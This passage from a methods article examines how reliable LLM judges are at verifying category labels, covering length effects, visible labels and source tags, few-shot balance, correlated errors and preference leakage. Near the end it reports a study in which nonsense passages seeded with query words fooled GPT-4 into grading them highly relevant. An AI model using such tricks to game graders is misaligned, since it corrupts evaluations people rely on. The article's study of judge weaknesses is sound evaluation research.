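| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 shows no clear decline, while Kev-4B loses 19 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The last column has only nine items, each worth 11 points, so its scores mean little. The columns also contain different items, so some of the differences between them may reflect how hard the items were. For a letter of 2,400 words, length alone shouldn't hurt a large current model's performance much. Length is a bigger concern for the small, cheap models that a team is likely to choose if it wants a verdict on every label.

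Some apparent length effects come from a model's input limit rather than its judgement. Of the 243 items in the full set, 27 were too long for Kev-4B, and Subramanian counted these as errors. Another decision model, d1-ultra, scored 45.9% on the full set but 73.8% on the items it answered, because it can take only 32,000 tokens. A team that records a missing verdict as a rejection will get a lower acceptance rate for long texts even if the judge is perfect. A long codebook makes this more likely because it takes up room in the same prompt.

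Even when all the text fits, the way accuracy changes with length varies between datasets. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, split each of six datasets into four equal groups by length and measured the accuracy of four judges in each group. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets: one of research reports, one of scientific surveys, and one of long chains of reasoning with a final answer to check. On a second set of research reports, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest group. On creative writing it didn't fall, and some judges did better on the longer pieces. On medical reviews there was no consistent pattern across judges.

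Length here means the length of the graded output. The judge still has to read that output, so the result is some guide to long source texts, and it is mainly a reason not to assume that longer is worse. Long items also differ from short ones in other ways, so if a judge accepts fewer labels for long letters, that may be because long letters are harder to label correctly.

Chen and colleagues describe a failure that closely resembles the case of the tenant's letter. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it covered simulating fields in general and only a few sentences addressed orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge had the whole answer and apparently gave credit for most of it. A judge with the whole letter could accept the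 label Repairs for the same reason.

### Selected evidence against whole histories

If surrounding text can mislead a judge, removing it should help. Hayashi and Shin (2026) tested this in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* with 180 questions about synthetic chatbot users. Each user had a conversation history of about 157,000 characters that revealed a preference somewhere. The judge had to pick which of four responses to a new request suited the user, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

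| What the judge read | Share of history | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| First 8,000 characters or so | 4.8% | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| First half | 49.6% | 36.1% | 48.3% |
| Retrieved sentences | 4.7% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Whole history | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Only the passage that reveals the preference | 1.1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Hayashi and Shin split the history into sentences, ranked them by the similarity of their embeddings to the user's request, and kept the best ones, up to 8,000 characters, in their original order. These sentences did about as well as the whole history, as did a summary of similar length. An equally long excerpt from the start of the history did much worse, since it contained the relevant passage for at most 6.7% of the questions.

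In the more striking bottom two rows, both judges were 15.6 points more accurate with the relevant passage alone than with the whole history, which includes that passage. The other 99% of the text made them less accurate. We can't simply do the same for labels, because finding the passage that decides a letter's category is most of the work of labelling it. Picking one of four responses is also a different task from accepting or rejecting a label.

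In 30 of the questions, the user had stated a preference and later asked the chatbot to forget it. On these, retrieval scored 16.7 points below the whole history with both judges, because it could retrieve the preference without the request to forget it. Retrieval could cause a similar problem with the housing codebook's borderline rule, under which a notice can change the category of a letter that lists many defects.

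Searching only for evidence of the label under review also biases the judge towards accepting it. Searching the tenant's letter for sentences similar to the definition of Repairs would bring up the mould and the boiler, and the judge would accept Repairs. The judge would accept Eviction if the search used that definition instead, because it would bring up the notice. It would be fairer to search with the definitions of all the plausible categories and give the judge the combined results.

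### Background that leaves the right answer unchanged

A judge can also change its verdict when someone adds text that shouldn't matter, or that explains the case without changing the correct answer. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models judge whether requests to a chatbot were safe. One dataset had 194 English requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, close to many of the models' training cut-offs. The other had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which needed local knowledge. Each judge saw the request alone, with a short explanation of the unfamiliar term, or with an explanation from a different request.

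The right explanation raised the average F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06 on the English requests. On the other dataset it brought no consistent benefit, and verdicts changed on fewer than 30% of requests, about half as often as on the English requests. The wrong explanations barely affected F1 on either dataset, which suggests that the gain came from the content of the explanation and not from the longer prompt. These explanations were only a few sentences long, however, so the experiment doesn't show what effect 1,800 words about mould would have.

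Accuracy can stay about the same even when many verdicts change. Because the right answer stays the same, every flip either corrects an error or introduces one. If c is the share of verdicts corrected and e is the share newly wrong, the flip rate is c + e, but accuracy changes by c − e. For example, if extra text flips 20% of verdicts and raises accuracy by 6 points, 13% of verdicts have gone from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong. If the new errors are mostly on one pipeline's labels, they put that pipeline at a disadvantage even though the judge is more accurate overall.

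Alloula and colleagues also changed the safety rules in the prompt, which is like changing a codebook. On the multilingual requests, judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when the new rules required changes to more than 15%. So a judge may be given the borderline rule and still apply a different definition of the category. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges responded to the new rules more than twice as strongly. Renaming the labels isn't a reliable fix, though, because in one condition accuracy under the new rules dropped from 68.4% to 49.4%.

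### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias, a judge's preference for longer answers regardless of quality, is a separate problem. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured it with 50 pairs of responses in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer response minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

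| Judge | Verbosity bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, so the evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers short answers is weak. The large differences between models are more convincing. In another 25 pairs, the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges, including those that didn't favour padding, preferred the complete response at least 88% of the time.

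Newer models still have a related bias. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was about 11 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. For Jev 1.14, another decision model, the gap was 12.9 points. The gap disappeared when Jev received a reference answer and only had to decide whether the response's final answer matched it.

Judging a label is more like that second task, since the judge compares a category with a text and the label has no prose to evaluate. Verbosity bias should therefore be a minor problem in classification, unless the prompt also includes the labeller's written reasons. A judge chosen for its low verbosity bias may still handle long letters poorly.

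### A test at several lengths

To find out how context length affects a judge, a team can ask it to judge the same labels for the same texts several times, changing only how much of each text is in the prompt. People should judge the labels from the same excerpts, but each person should see a given text at only one length, because they can't forget what they read in a longer excerpt. The team then plots the share of labels accepted against excerpt length, with one line for the judge and one for the people.

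Here are invented results for 200 letters whose labels came from the first 500 words:

| Words read | Judge accepts | People accept |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 92% | 90% |
| First 1,000 | 91% | 83% |
| First 2,000 | 89% | 74% |
| Whole letter | 87% | 70% |

Let J(L) and H(L) be the shares that the judge and the people accept after reading L words, and let F be the share of labels that really fit, here the 70% that people accept after reading whole letters. The amount by which the judge overrates the pipeline splits into two parts:

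J(L) − F = [J(L) − H(L)] + [H(L) − F]

The first bracket is the judge's error on the text it was shown, and the second is the error from using an excerpt. At 500 words, the judge overrates the pipeline by 22 points, 2 from the judge's own error and 20 from the excerpt. With whole letters, the excerpt error is gone, but the judge still overrates the pipeline by 17 points. A team that compared the judge with people only at 500 words would have thought it very accurate. If the judge's line had fallen to about 70%, as the people's did, showing it whole letters would have solved the problem.

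For labels chosen from the whole letter, both lines should normally rise as the excerpt gets longer, because a correct label can look unsupported in a short excerpt. Running the test on both pipelines shows how much of the gap between their scores depends on where the team cut the text. The test also avoids comparing short letters with long ones, which would need a regression to adjust for their other differences.

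The excerpts should follow the pipeline's own truncation rule, whether that keeps the opening or both ends. The team should report failed calls separately from rejections, and the number of individual verdicts that change as well as the overall acceptance rate. It could also add a condition in which it keeps the passage that decides the category and pads it with unrelated paragraphs from other letters. If acceptance changes in that condition, the extra text is the cause, because the deciding passage is still there.

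## Labels and source tags that the judge can see

A judge that gets the tenant's whole letter and the whole codebook is also told which category the pipeline chose, and has to decide whether it fits. If the category is Repairs, the mould, the boiler and the eleven emails all look like reasons to accept it. To test the label, the judge would also have to look for reasons against it, which here are a notice and a request in the last paragraph. When people look mainly for evidence that supports an answer they already have, psychologists call it confirmation bias. Having a language model write out its reasons before its verdict may make the problem worse, because the verdict then follows from a list of points that all favour the label.

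The prompt has to include the label, because the judge is reviewing it, but can leave out a source tag such as "coded by a senior caseworker" or "coded by a model from a summary". Tests should check that the judge's verdict changes when the label goes from right to wrong and stays the same when only the tag changes.

### Judging matches between two databases

The most detailed experiment on visible labels comes from entity alignment, the task of deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) took pairs that a matching system had marked "match" or "non-match" and asked LLM judges to score each decision from 0 to 10. The judges' task is much like judging labels from a codebook with two categories.

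The pairs came from two general-knowledge datasets (DBpedia with Wikidata, and DBpedia with YAGO) and a medical one. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, and the main matching systems were EasyEA and NeuSymEA. For each combination, the sample had 250 pairs that the system had matched and, as non-matches, 250 random pairs that it hadn't.

Two of the three prompts showed the system's decision. With one of these, the judge had to reason through eight steps without using outside knowledge, and with the other it only had to give a score. The third prompt hid the decision, and the judge had to estimate how likely the entries were to be the same thing.

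Ravideshik and Kejriwal measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve. They define this as the probability that a randomly chosen right decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the decision visible, the area ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. With it hidden, the area was 0.98 to 1.00 for NeuSymEA and 0.93 to 0.95 for EasyEA on the medical pairs, but only about 0.5 for EasyEA on DBpedia–YAGO. These are the results for NeuSymEA on DBpedia–YAGO:

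| Judge | Eight-step prompt | Short prompt | Decision hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.509 | 0.197 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.243 | 0.123 | 0.999 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.129 | 0.477 | 1.000 |

Ravideshik and Kejriwal call the failure "anchor bias", meaning the judge defends the decision it sees instead of weighing the evidence. Taken literally, 0.129 means Claude nearly always scored wrong decisions above right ones.

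However, the paper's other figures suggest that the calculation measured something else. NeuSymEA's top match is right for 97.3% of entries in this dataset, and "non-match" is almost always right for a random pair, so about 99% of the decisions shown to the judge should have been right. If a judge accepts nearly all of them, about 99% of those it accepts should also be right, but the paper reports about 50%. That figure makes sense only if the calculation counted every "match" decision as right and every "non-match" decision as wrong.

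The 0.129 then means that Claude scored "non-match" decisions higher than "match" decisions, by 1.6 points on average. This is reasonable, because it is easier to be sure that two random entries differ than that two similar ones are the same. When the prompt hid the decision, Claude's score estimated how likely the entries were to match, so the system's matches scored higher than random pairs. Telling matches from random pairs is an easy test, like the random alternative category in TnT-LLM's pairwise comparison.

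The human ratings also make a collapse seem unlikely. Ravideshik and Kejriwal themselves scored 102 pairs under all three prompts, including some harder non-matches with similar names, and their kappa with each other was 0.902. When the decision was visible, the three judges' kappas with the human consensus were 0.743, 0.812 and 0.871 (Claude's). The two annotators couldn't see each other's scores, but they saw the system's decision under two of the prompts, so it may have swayed them as well as the judges.

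### One flip worked by hand

The flip experiment gives better evidence about how a visible decision affects scores. Ravideshik and Kejriwal had each judge score 100 pairs per condition twice, once with the system's decision and once with the opposite one, and changed nothing else in the prompt. Flip sensitivity is the share of pairs whose score moved by more than 2 points. Label following is the share whose score fell when "match" became "non-match" or rose when "non-match" became "match".

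One of their examples pairs a DBpedia entry for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* with a Wikidata entry for the whole film series. The system correctly decided "non-match", but the judge gave that decision only 3 out of 10. Suppose the judge gives 8 when the prompt shows "match" instead. The pair would then count towards flip sensitivity because the score moved by 5 points, and towards label following because the score rose when the decision became "match". Yet both scores would reflect the same mistaken judgment that the entries match, not a preference for whichever decision was shown. The model made the same mistake when the decision was hidden, rating a match at 8 out of 10.

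Three imaginary judges show what the two measures can distinguish. Each scores 50 right "match" decisions and 50 right "non-match" decisions, and then their opposites:

| Judge | Flip sensitivity | Label following |
|---|---|---|
| Always knows the right answer | 100% | 50% |
| Approves whatever decision it sees | 0% | 0% |
| Thinks every pair is a match | 100% | 100% |

The judge that is always correct gives every right decision 10 and every flipped one 0. Its score drops on all 100 pairs, but only the drops on the 50 original matches count as label following. The judge that approves everything gives both the right and the flipped decision 10, so its scores don't change.

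These are the real results under the eight-step prompt, with flip sensitivity before the slash and label following after it:

| Dataset and system | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia–Wikidata, EasyEA | 64% / 17% | 71% / 29% | 99% / 50% |
| DBpedia–Wikidata, NeuSymEA | 62% / 41% | 81% / 46% | 95% / 47% |
| DBpedia–YAGO, EasyEA | 53% / 43% | 65% / 53% | 83% / 65% |
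| DBpedia–YAGO, NeuSymEA | 57% / 39% | 90% / 48% | 94% / 48% |
| Medical, EasyEA | 54% / 32% | 61% / 35% | 92% / 51% |

Ravideshik and Kejriwal raise the main objection to reading these figures as bias. A judge of correctness has to change its score when a right decision becomes a wrong one, so some sensitivity to the label is appropriate. They also point out that hiding the decision turns judging into prediction, so the better results under that prompt don't show that hiding the decision caused the improvement.

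The objection can go further than the paper takes it. A judge that defended whatever label it saw would have a flip sensitivity near zero, so high sensitivity is evidence against that bias. The paper calls it a paradox that the strongest model is the most sensitive to the label. But Claude's results on four of the five rows are close to those of the judge that always knows the right answer, so there may be no paradox.

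The exception is EasyEA on DBpedia–YAGO, where label following reached 65% under the eight-step prompt and 80% under the short one. Ravideshik and Kejriwal suspect that the near-identical names in that dataset caused this. But the models separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly on NeuSymEA's pairs, which came from the same dataset. With the decision hidden, GPT-4o leaned towards a match on roughly 63% of EasyEA's supposed non-matches, which is far too many for random pairs. Many may have been matches that the sampling had mislabelled, in which case the judges would have been right to raise their scores when "non-match" became "match".

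Under the eight-step prompt, GPT-4o-mini's score changed by 2 points or less between the "match" and "non-match" labels on 36% to 47% of pairs, compared with 1% to 17% for Claude. The two labels can't both be right, so a judge that gives each an 8 is approving whatever it sees, while one that gives each a 5 is unsure. The published figures don't separate these cases. The eight steps don't seem to have helped. With the short prompt, the average shift was larger in all 15 conditions, and GPT-4o-mini's share of nearly unchanged scores fell to between 10% and 24%.

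### A flip test for category labels

The housing codebook has thirty categories, so a label has no single opposite, but a team can use its strongest rival instead. For the tenant's letter, it would ask the judge whether Repairs fits and, in a separate prompt, whether Eviction fits. Suppose it does this for 100 letters and the judge accepts exactly one category for 70 of them, both for 25 and neither for 5. If each letter can have only one right category, the team knows without human verdicts that at least 25 of the acceptances are wrong. It still needs people to judge the letters to find out how often the judge accepted only the wrong category.

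A judge that accepts both categories may have been swayed by the visible label, or it may be unable to tell the categories apart. To find out which, the team can put both definitions in every prompt and always ask which category fits better. One version marks Repairs as the pipeline's choice, another marks Eviction, and a third marks neither. If the judge picks Eviction when nothing is marked but Repairs when Repairs is marked, the mark changed its answer. The unmarked version removes the pipeline's choice but keeps the task the same, which makes it the matched control that Ravideshik and Kejriwal's design lacks.

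### Human, expert and date tags

A tag says nothing about the text or the category, so any consistent shift it causes is easier to interpret. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two responses, using 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a sentence after the responses about who or what had written each one, or when, and then swapped the tags. GPT-4o's results include these:

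| Tags on first and second response | Chooses first | Chooses first after swap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 1950, explanations | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| 2025 and 1950, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Expert and unknown, explanations | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Human and unknown, explanations | 54% | 47% | 7 points |
| Human and LLM, explanations | 45% | 41% | 4 points |
| Human and LLM, stories | 78% | 62% | 16 points |

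With 100 pairs, each point is one pair, so the 4-point difference could easily be noise. The effect of the date tags on explanations is too large to be noise. Gemini was less sensitive to dates (16 points on explanations and 4 on stories) but more sensitive to human and LLM tags on stories (22 points). Verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancel out in these net differences, so the tags may have changed more verdicts than the figures show.

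Judges have some reason to use source tags, because an explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right. But a judge that uses the tags can't provide an independent check. If the housing office wants to know whether its senior caseworkers label letters better than a model does, a judge that favors labels tagged "senior caseworker" can't tell them, because its verdict already depends on the assumption that they do.

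The judges also had to give a short reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned a tag.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six models and added tags for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's date figures are identical in both papers, so they probably count as one result. Two judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons when comparing explanations, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. When comparing stories, they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of their reasons, and their choices shifted by 31 and 29 points.

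Judges almost never mentioned the source tags, even though Gemma's choices on stories shifted by 45 points towards the response tagged as human. The largest effect was a 74-point shift by Qwen towards stories by "educated" authors. Gender tags had no consistent effect. When explanations carried ethnicity tags, Gemma mentioned the tags in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, but their choices barely changed. A judge's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to whether a tag affected its verdict, and a team has to swap the tags to find out.

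Most of these models are now old, and small influences can easily sway a choice between two similar responses. But a tag can also sway a judge that checks the facts for itself, as in a case described in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026). Two judges inspected the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false note from an "expert" pre-screener. It deferred to the note and failed the migration, scoring it 0.70, while the other judge scored it 0.99. A remark such as "flagged by quality control" next to a category label could have a similar effect.

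### Flipped tags and placebo tags

A tag can affect a judge through its meaning or just by being there. To separate the two, an experimenter can swap the tags or replace them with a placebo, a tag that looks official but carries no relevant information. If the effect comes from the meaning, swapping the tags should reverse the judge's preference, and a placebo should have no effect.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried both on five small open models that compared two summaries of the same document. In the main control set, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The standard tags presented summary 1 as the work of an LLM and summary 2 as the work of an older, extractive method. The table shows how often each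 judge preferred summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons with a plain prompt:

| Judge | No tags | Standard tags | Flipped tags | Placebo tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without tags, the judges split their choices fairly evenly. The standard tags moved all five towards summary 1. A preference for LLM writing doesn't seem to explain this, because flipping the tags should then have moved the judges towards summary 2, and it didn't do so for any of them. The placebo tags also had large effects, though they moved Qwen in the opposite direction.

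So the presence of tags seems to matter more than their meaning. But it's odd that the judges kept preferring summary 1 under opposite tags, since the texts were nearly equivalent and Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order. Perhaps tags made the judges pick whichever summary came first and the randomisation failed, or perhaps the flipped condition has some other fault. A separate subset presented the identical summary under different tags, which is a cleaner control than paraphrases.

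*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gives better evidence that meaning can matter. Its judges scored selections from narratives, a task designed so that writing style couldn't reveal who had made them. Telling a judge that a selection was its own or another's was enough to bias its scores, and the bias went in both directions. (Whether judges favour related models when there are no tags is a separate question.)

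Tapwal and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This worked well without tags, and the judges called 710 to 840 of the 1,000 pairs ties. With the standard tags, they called only 76 to 215 pairs ties. The second made the judge write notes with quotations from the texts, score the summaries using only those notes, and then give a verdict. The judges then called 824 to 937 pairs ties without tags and 825 to 925 with them.

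That difference is impressive, but "tie" was nearly always the right answer in this dataset, so a judge that had merely started answering "tie" more often would do equally well. For category labels, where "tie" isn't an option, a team could have the judge first write down what the tenant wants the office to do, with a quotation, and only then show it the label. This goes further than the tested procedure, in which the tags were visible from the start.

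### People respond to source tags too

Human verdicts are a good check on tag effects only if the people don't see the tags. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same experiment on people and models, using answers to health questions. Health professionals wrote half the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half. Each answer was tagged "human-authored" in some trials and "AI-generated" in others. Forty people without medical training each rated their trust in 12 answers on a five-point scale, and nobody saw the same answer under both tags.

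People rated answers with the human tag 3.80 on average and answers with the AI tag 3.67. This 0.13-point difference is modest, and smaller than the 0.23-point difference between answers actually written by GPT-4o (3.85) and those written by the professionals (3.62). All eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also gave higher ratings under the human tag, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

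Eye tracking showed that people looked at the tag more often when it was "human" and at the answer more often when the tag was "AI". They seem to have checked the answer more closely when they trusted its source less. Sun and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in several open models by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Per word, the tag got more attention than the answer, especially when the tag was "human".

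However, a placebo tag got the most attention, so attention doesn't measure trust. The models' uncertainty is more informative. They spread their probabilities more widely over the five possible ratings under the AI tag than under the human tag, and the spread under the placebo was close to that under the human tag. This suggests that the meaning of "AI-generated" had an effect beyond that of having a tag.

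*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues biased people's judgments of logical fallacies more than LLMs' judgments. The kind of task may matter, since the author of health advice is part of the reason to trust or doubt it, while a judge can identify a fallacy from the argument and a definition. Judging whether a category fits is similar to identifying a fallacy, because it depends on the letter and the codebook.

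That is some reason to expect tags to have less effect when a model judges category labels with the full definitions in its prompt. But none of these experiments used category labels, and deleting a tag has no downside.

### Accepting and rejecting examples in the judge's prompt

A judge's prompt often includes a few worked examples with verdicts, which are visible labels for other items. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the balance of accepting and rejecting examples changes a judge's leniency. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, read questions about videos and decided whether a model's answer agreed with a reference answer. They kept the answers fixed and changed the judge's four examples, using 200 items from each of two datasets.

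Two people labelled the same items without seeing the judge's decisions, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. These are the results for the dataset NExT-QA, with sensitivity and specificity worked out from the published error counts:

| Accepting examples out of four | Judge accepts | Consensus accepts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 73% | 62% |
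| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 63% | 54% |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 68% | 62% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 94% | 24% |

With three accepting examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than the human consensus, and 19.5 points higher on the other dataset, MSVD-QA. Three rejecting examples had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so accepting examples strengthen that tendency while rejecting ones mostly offset it. Recording the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" would have tested this explanation, but they didn't do so.

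The result comes from one small judge and one set of three accepting examples, and that set also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix can't explain so large a jump, because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types. When prompts had a single example, acceptance rates were also higher with an accepting example than with a rejecting one, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. But in those runs the model that wrote the answers also saw the example, so the answers could have changed too. The acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across five single examples, which is a good reason to average over several sets.

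Balanced examples brought the judge's acceptance rate close to the human rate, but many of its verdicts were still wrong. With the first balanced set, the judge made 40 wrong acceptances and 42 wrong rejections in 200 verdicts, which nearly cancelled out. Its kappa with the human consensus was only about 0.17, slightly below the 0.195 for the lenient prompt. By the formula for expected acceptance rates, a true 14-point difference between two pipelines would shrink to about 2.4 points with that balanced set, about 2.5 with the lenient prompt, and about 5 with the set that had only one accepting example.

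If the judge sees the same examples for both pipelines, a set with too many accepted labels mainly inflates both scores. The judge can favour one pipeline when a team draws each pipeline's examples from that pipeline's own checked labels. The more accurate pipeline then supplies more examples of accepted labels, which may make the judge more lenient towards it and exaggerate its lead. Using one balanced set of examples for every pipeline avoids this.

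## When labeller and judge share a model or respond to the same wording

The judge may still accept Repairs even if a team removes every tag, shows it the whole letter and balances its examples. Suppose the labeller read all 2,400 words but put too much weight on the mould and the boiler. A judge that runs on the same model will probably weigh the letter the same way and confirm the mistake. Statisticians call this correlated error, meaning that two raters make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance.

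### Accepted errors when mistakes overlap

Take 1,000 letters and a labeller that picks the right category for 800 of them. The judge would also get 800 right if it labelled the letters itself, and it accepts a label only if it would have chosen the same category. Let w be the number of letters that both models get wrong. Both then get 600 + w right, and the judge accepts all of those labels. It also accepts a wrong label if it would have made the same wrong choice. If that happens for a share m of the w letters, then:

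wrong labels accepted = m × w

all labels accepted = 600 + w + m × w

In the table, m is 0.6 in every row except the last, where it is 1 because the judge is in effect a copy of the labeller.

| Letters both get wrong | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Acceptance rate | Wrong share of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (independent mistakes) | 640 | 24 | 66.4% | 3.6% |
| 120 | 720 | 72 | 79.2% | 9.1% |
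| 200 | 800 | 120 | 92.0% | 13.0% |
| 200 (a copy) | 800 | 200 | 100.0% | 20.0% |

Both models are 80% accurate in every row, but the independent judge underrates the pipeline by almost 14 points and the copy overrates it by 20. Two equally accurate pipelines could therefore score 34 points apart if one used the judge's own model and the other used an unrelated one. The estimate in the second row looks almost perfect only because 80 wrong rejections nearly cancel 72 wrong acceptances.

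The 0.6 comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

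Two models with nothing in common might still choose the same wrong label more often than they would at random, because some wrong labels are much more plausible than others. Whatever the reason for the match, the judge's verdict is the same. For example, "Repairs" is a plausible but wrong label for the tenant's letter, and the judge confirms it whenever both models choose it.

Kim and colleagues also used strong models as judges, treating their answers as correct, which is the rule in the table. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially ones from the same provider. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake.

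### Questions the judge cannot answer

Real judges don't have to label a text themselves before accepting a label, so they might recognise a right answer that they couldn't have produced. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025) with 160 finance questions written by professionals and 40 maths and reasoning questions. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as right or wrong. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (kappa), split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly.

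| Reference answer | One answer, GPT-4o had been right | One answer, GPT-4o had been wrong | Pair of answers, GPT-4o had been right | Pair of answers, GPT-4o had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it had answered incorrectly. A correct reference raised its agreement with the experts to a kappa above 0.8, so although those questions may be harder to judge, that can't be the whole explanation. The experts saw the same references, which probably added to the agreement.

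A reference can help even if a model wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' kappa averaged 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, and 0.69 with a human-written one. A deliberately wrong reference lowered it to 0.21. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the maths and reasoning questions were wrong or badly reasoned, so checking matters.

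For a category label, the reference would be the letter's correct category, and a team that had the correct category for every letter wouldn't need a judge. But the team can ask the judge to label a sample of letters without seeing the pipeline's labels, then compare the judge's labels with human ones. If the judge repeatedly puts eviction letters under Repairs, its approval of a Repairs label is weak evidence that the label is right.

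### Preference for related writing

A judge may also favour text from a related model, whether or not the two make the same mistakes. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge than it does on average with both teachers. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. Li and colleagues average the scores of the two students. These are the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini when the judges were related to the teachers in different ways:

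| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, and both pairs with high scores included Gemini, so some of the effect may be specific to Gemini.

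The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' writing. Style still seems to matter, because the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing the formatting lowered the score to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

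Like verbosity bias, this preference should matter little when the judge sees only labels, but it may matter more if the prompt includes a summary or rationale by the labelling model. Shared mistakes are a bigger worry. For example, Wan and colleagues trained small classifiers on GPT-4's labels. Such a classifier can learn GPT-4's mistakes, and GPT-4 would probably accept those mistakes if it were the judge.

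### Planted query words and added apologies

Unrelated models can make the same mistake if the same words mislead them both. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, using nine models that graded search results from 0 to 3. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected. The researchers then created nonsense passages by inserting the query into 100 random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant".

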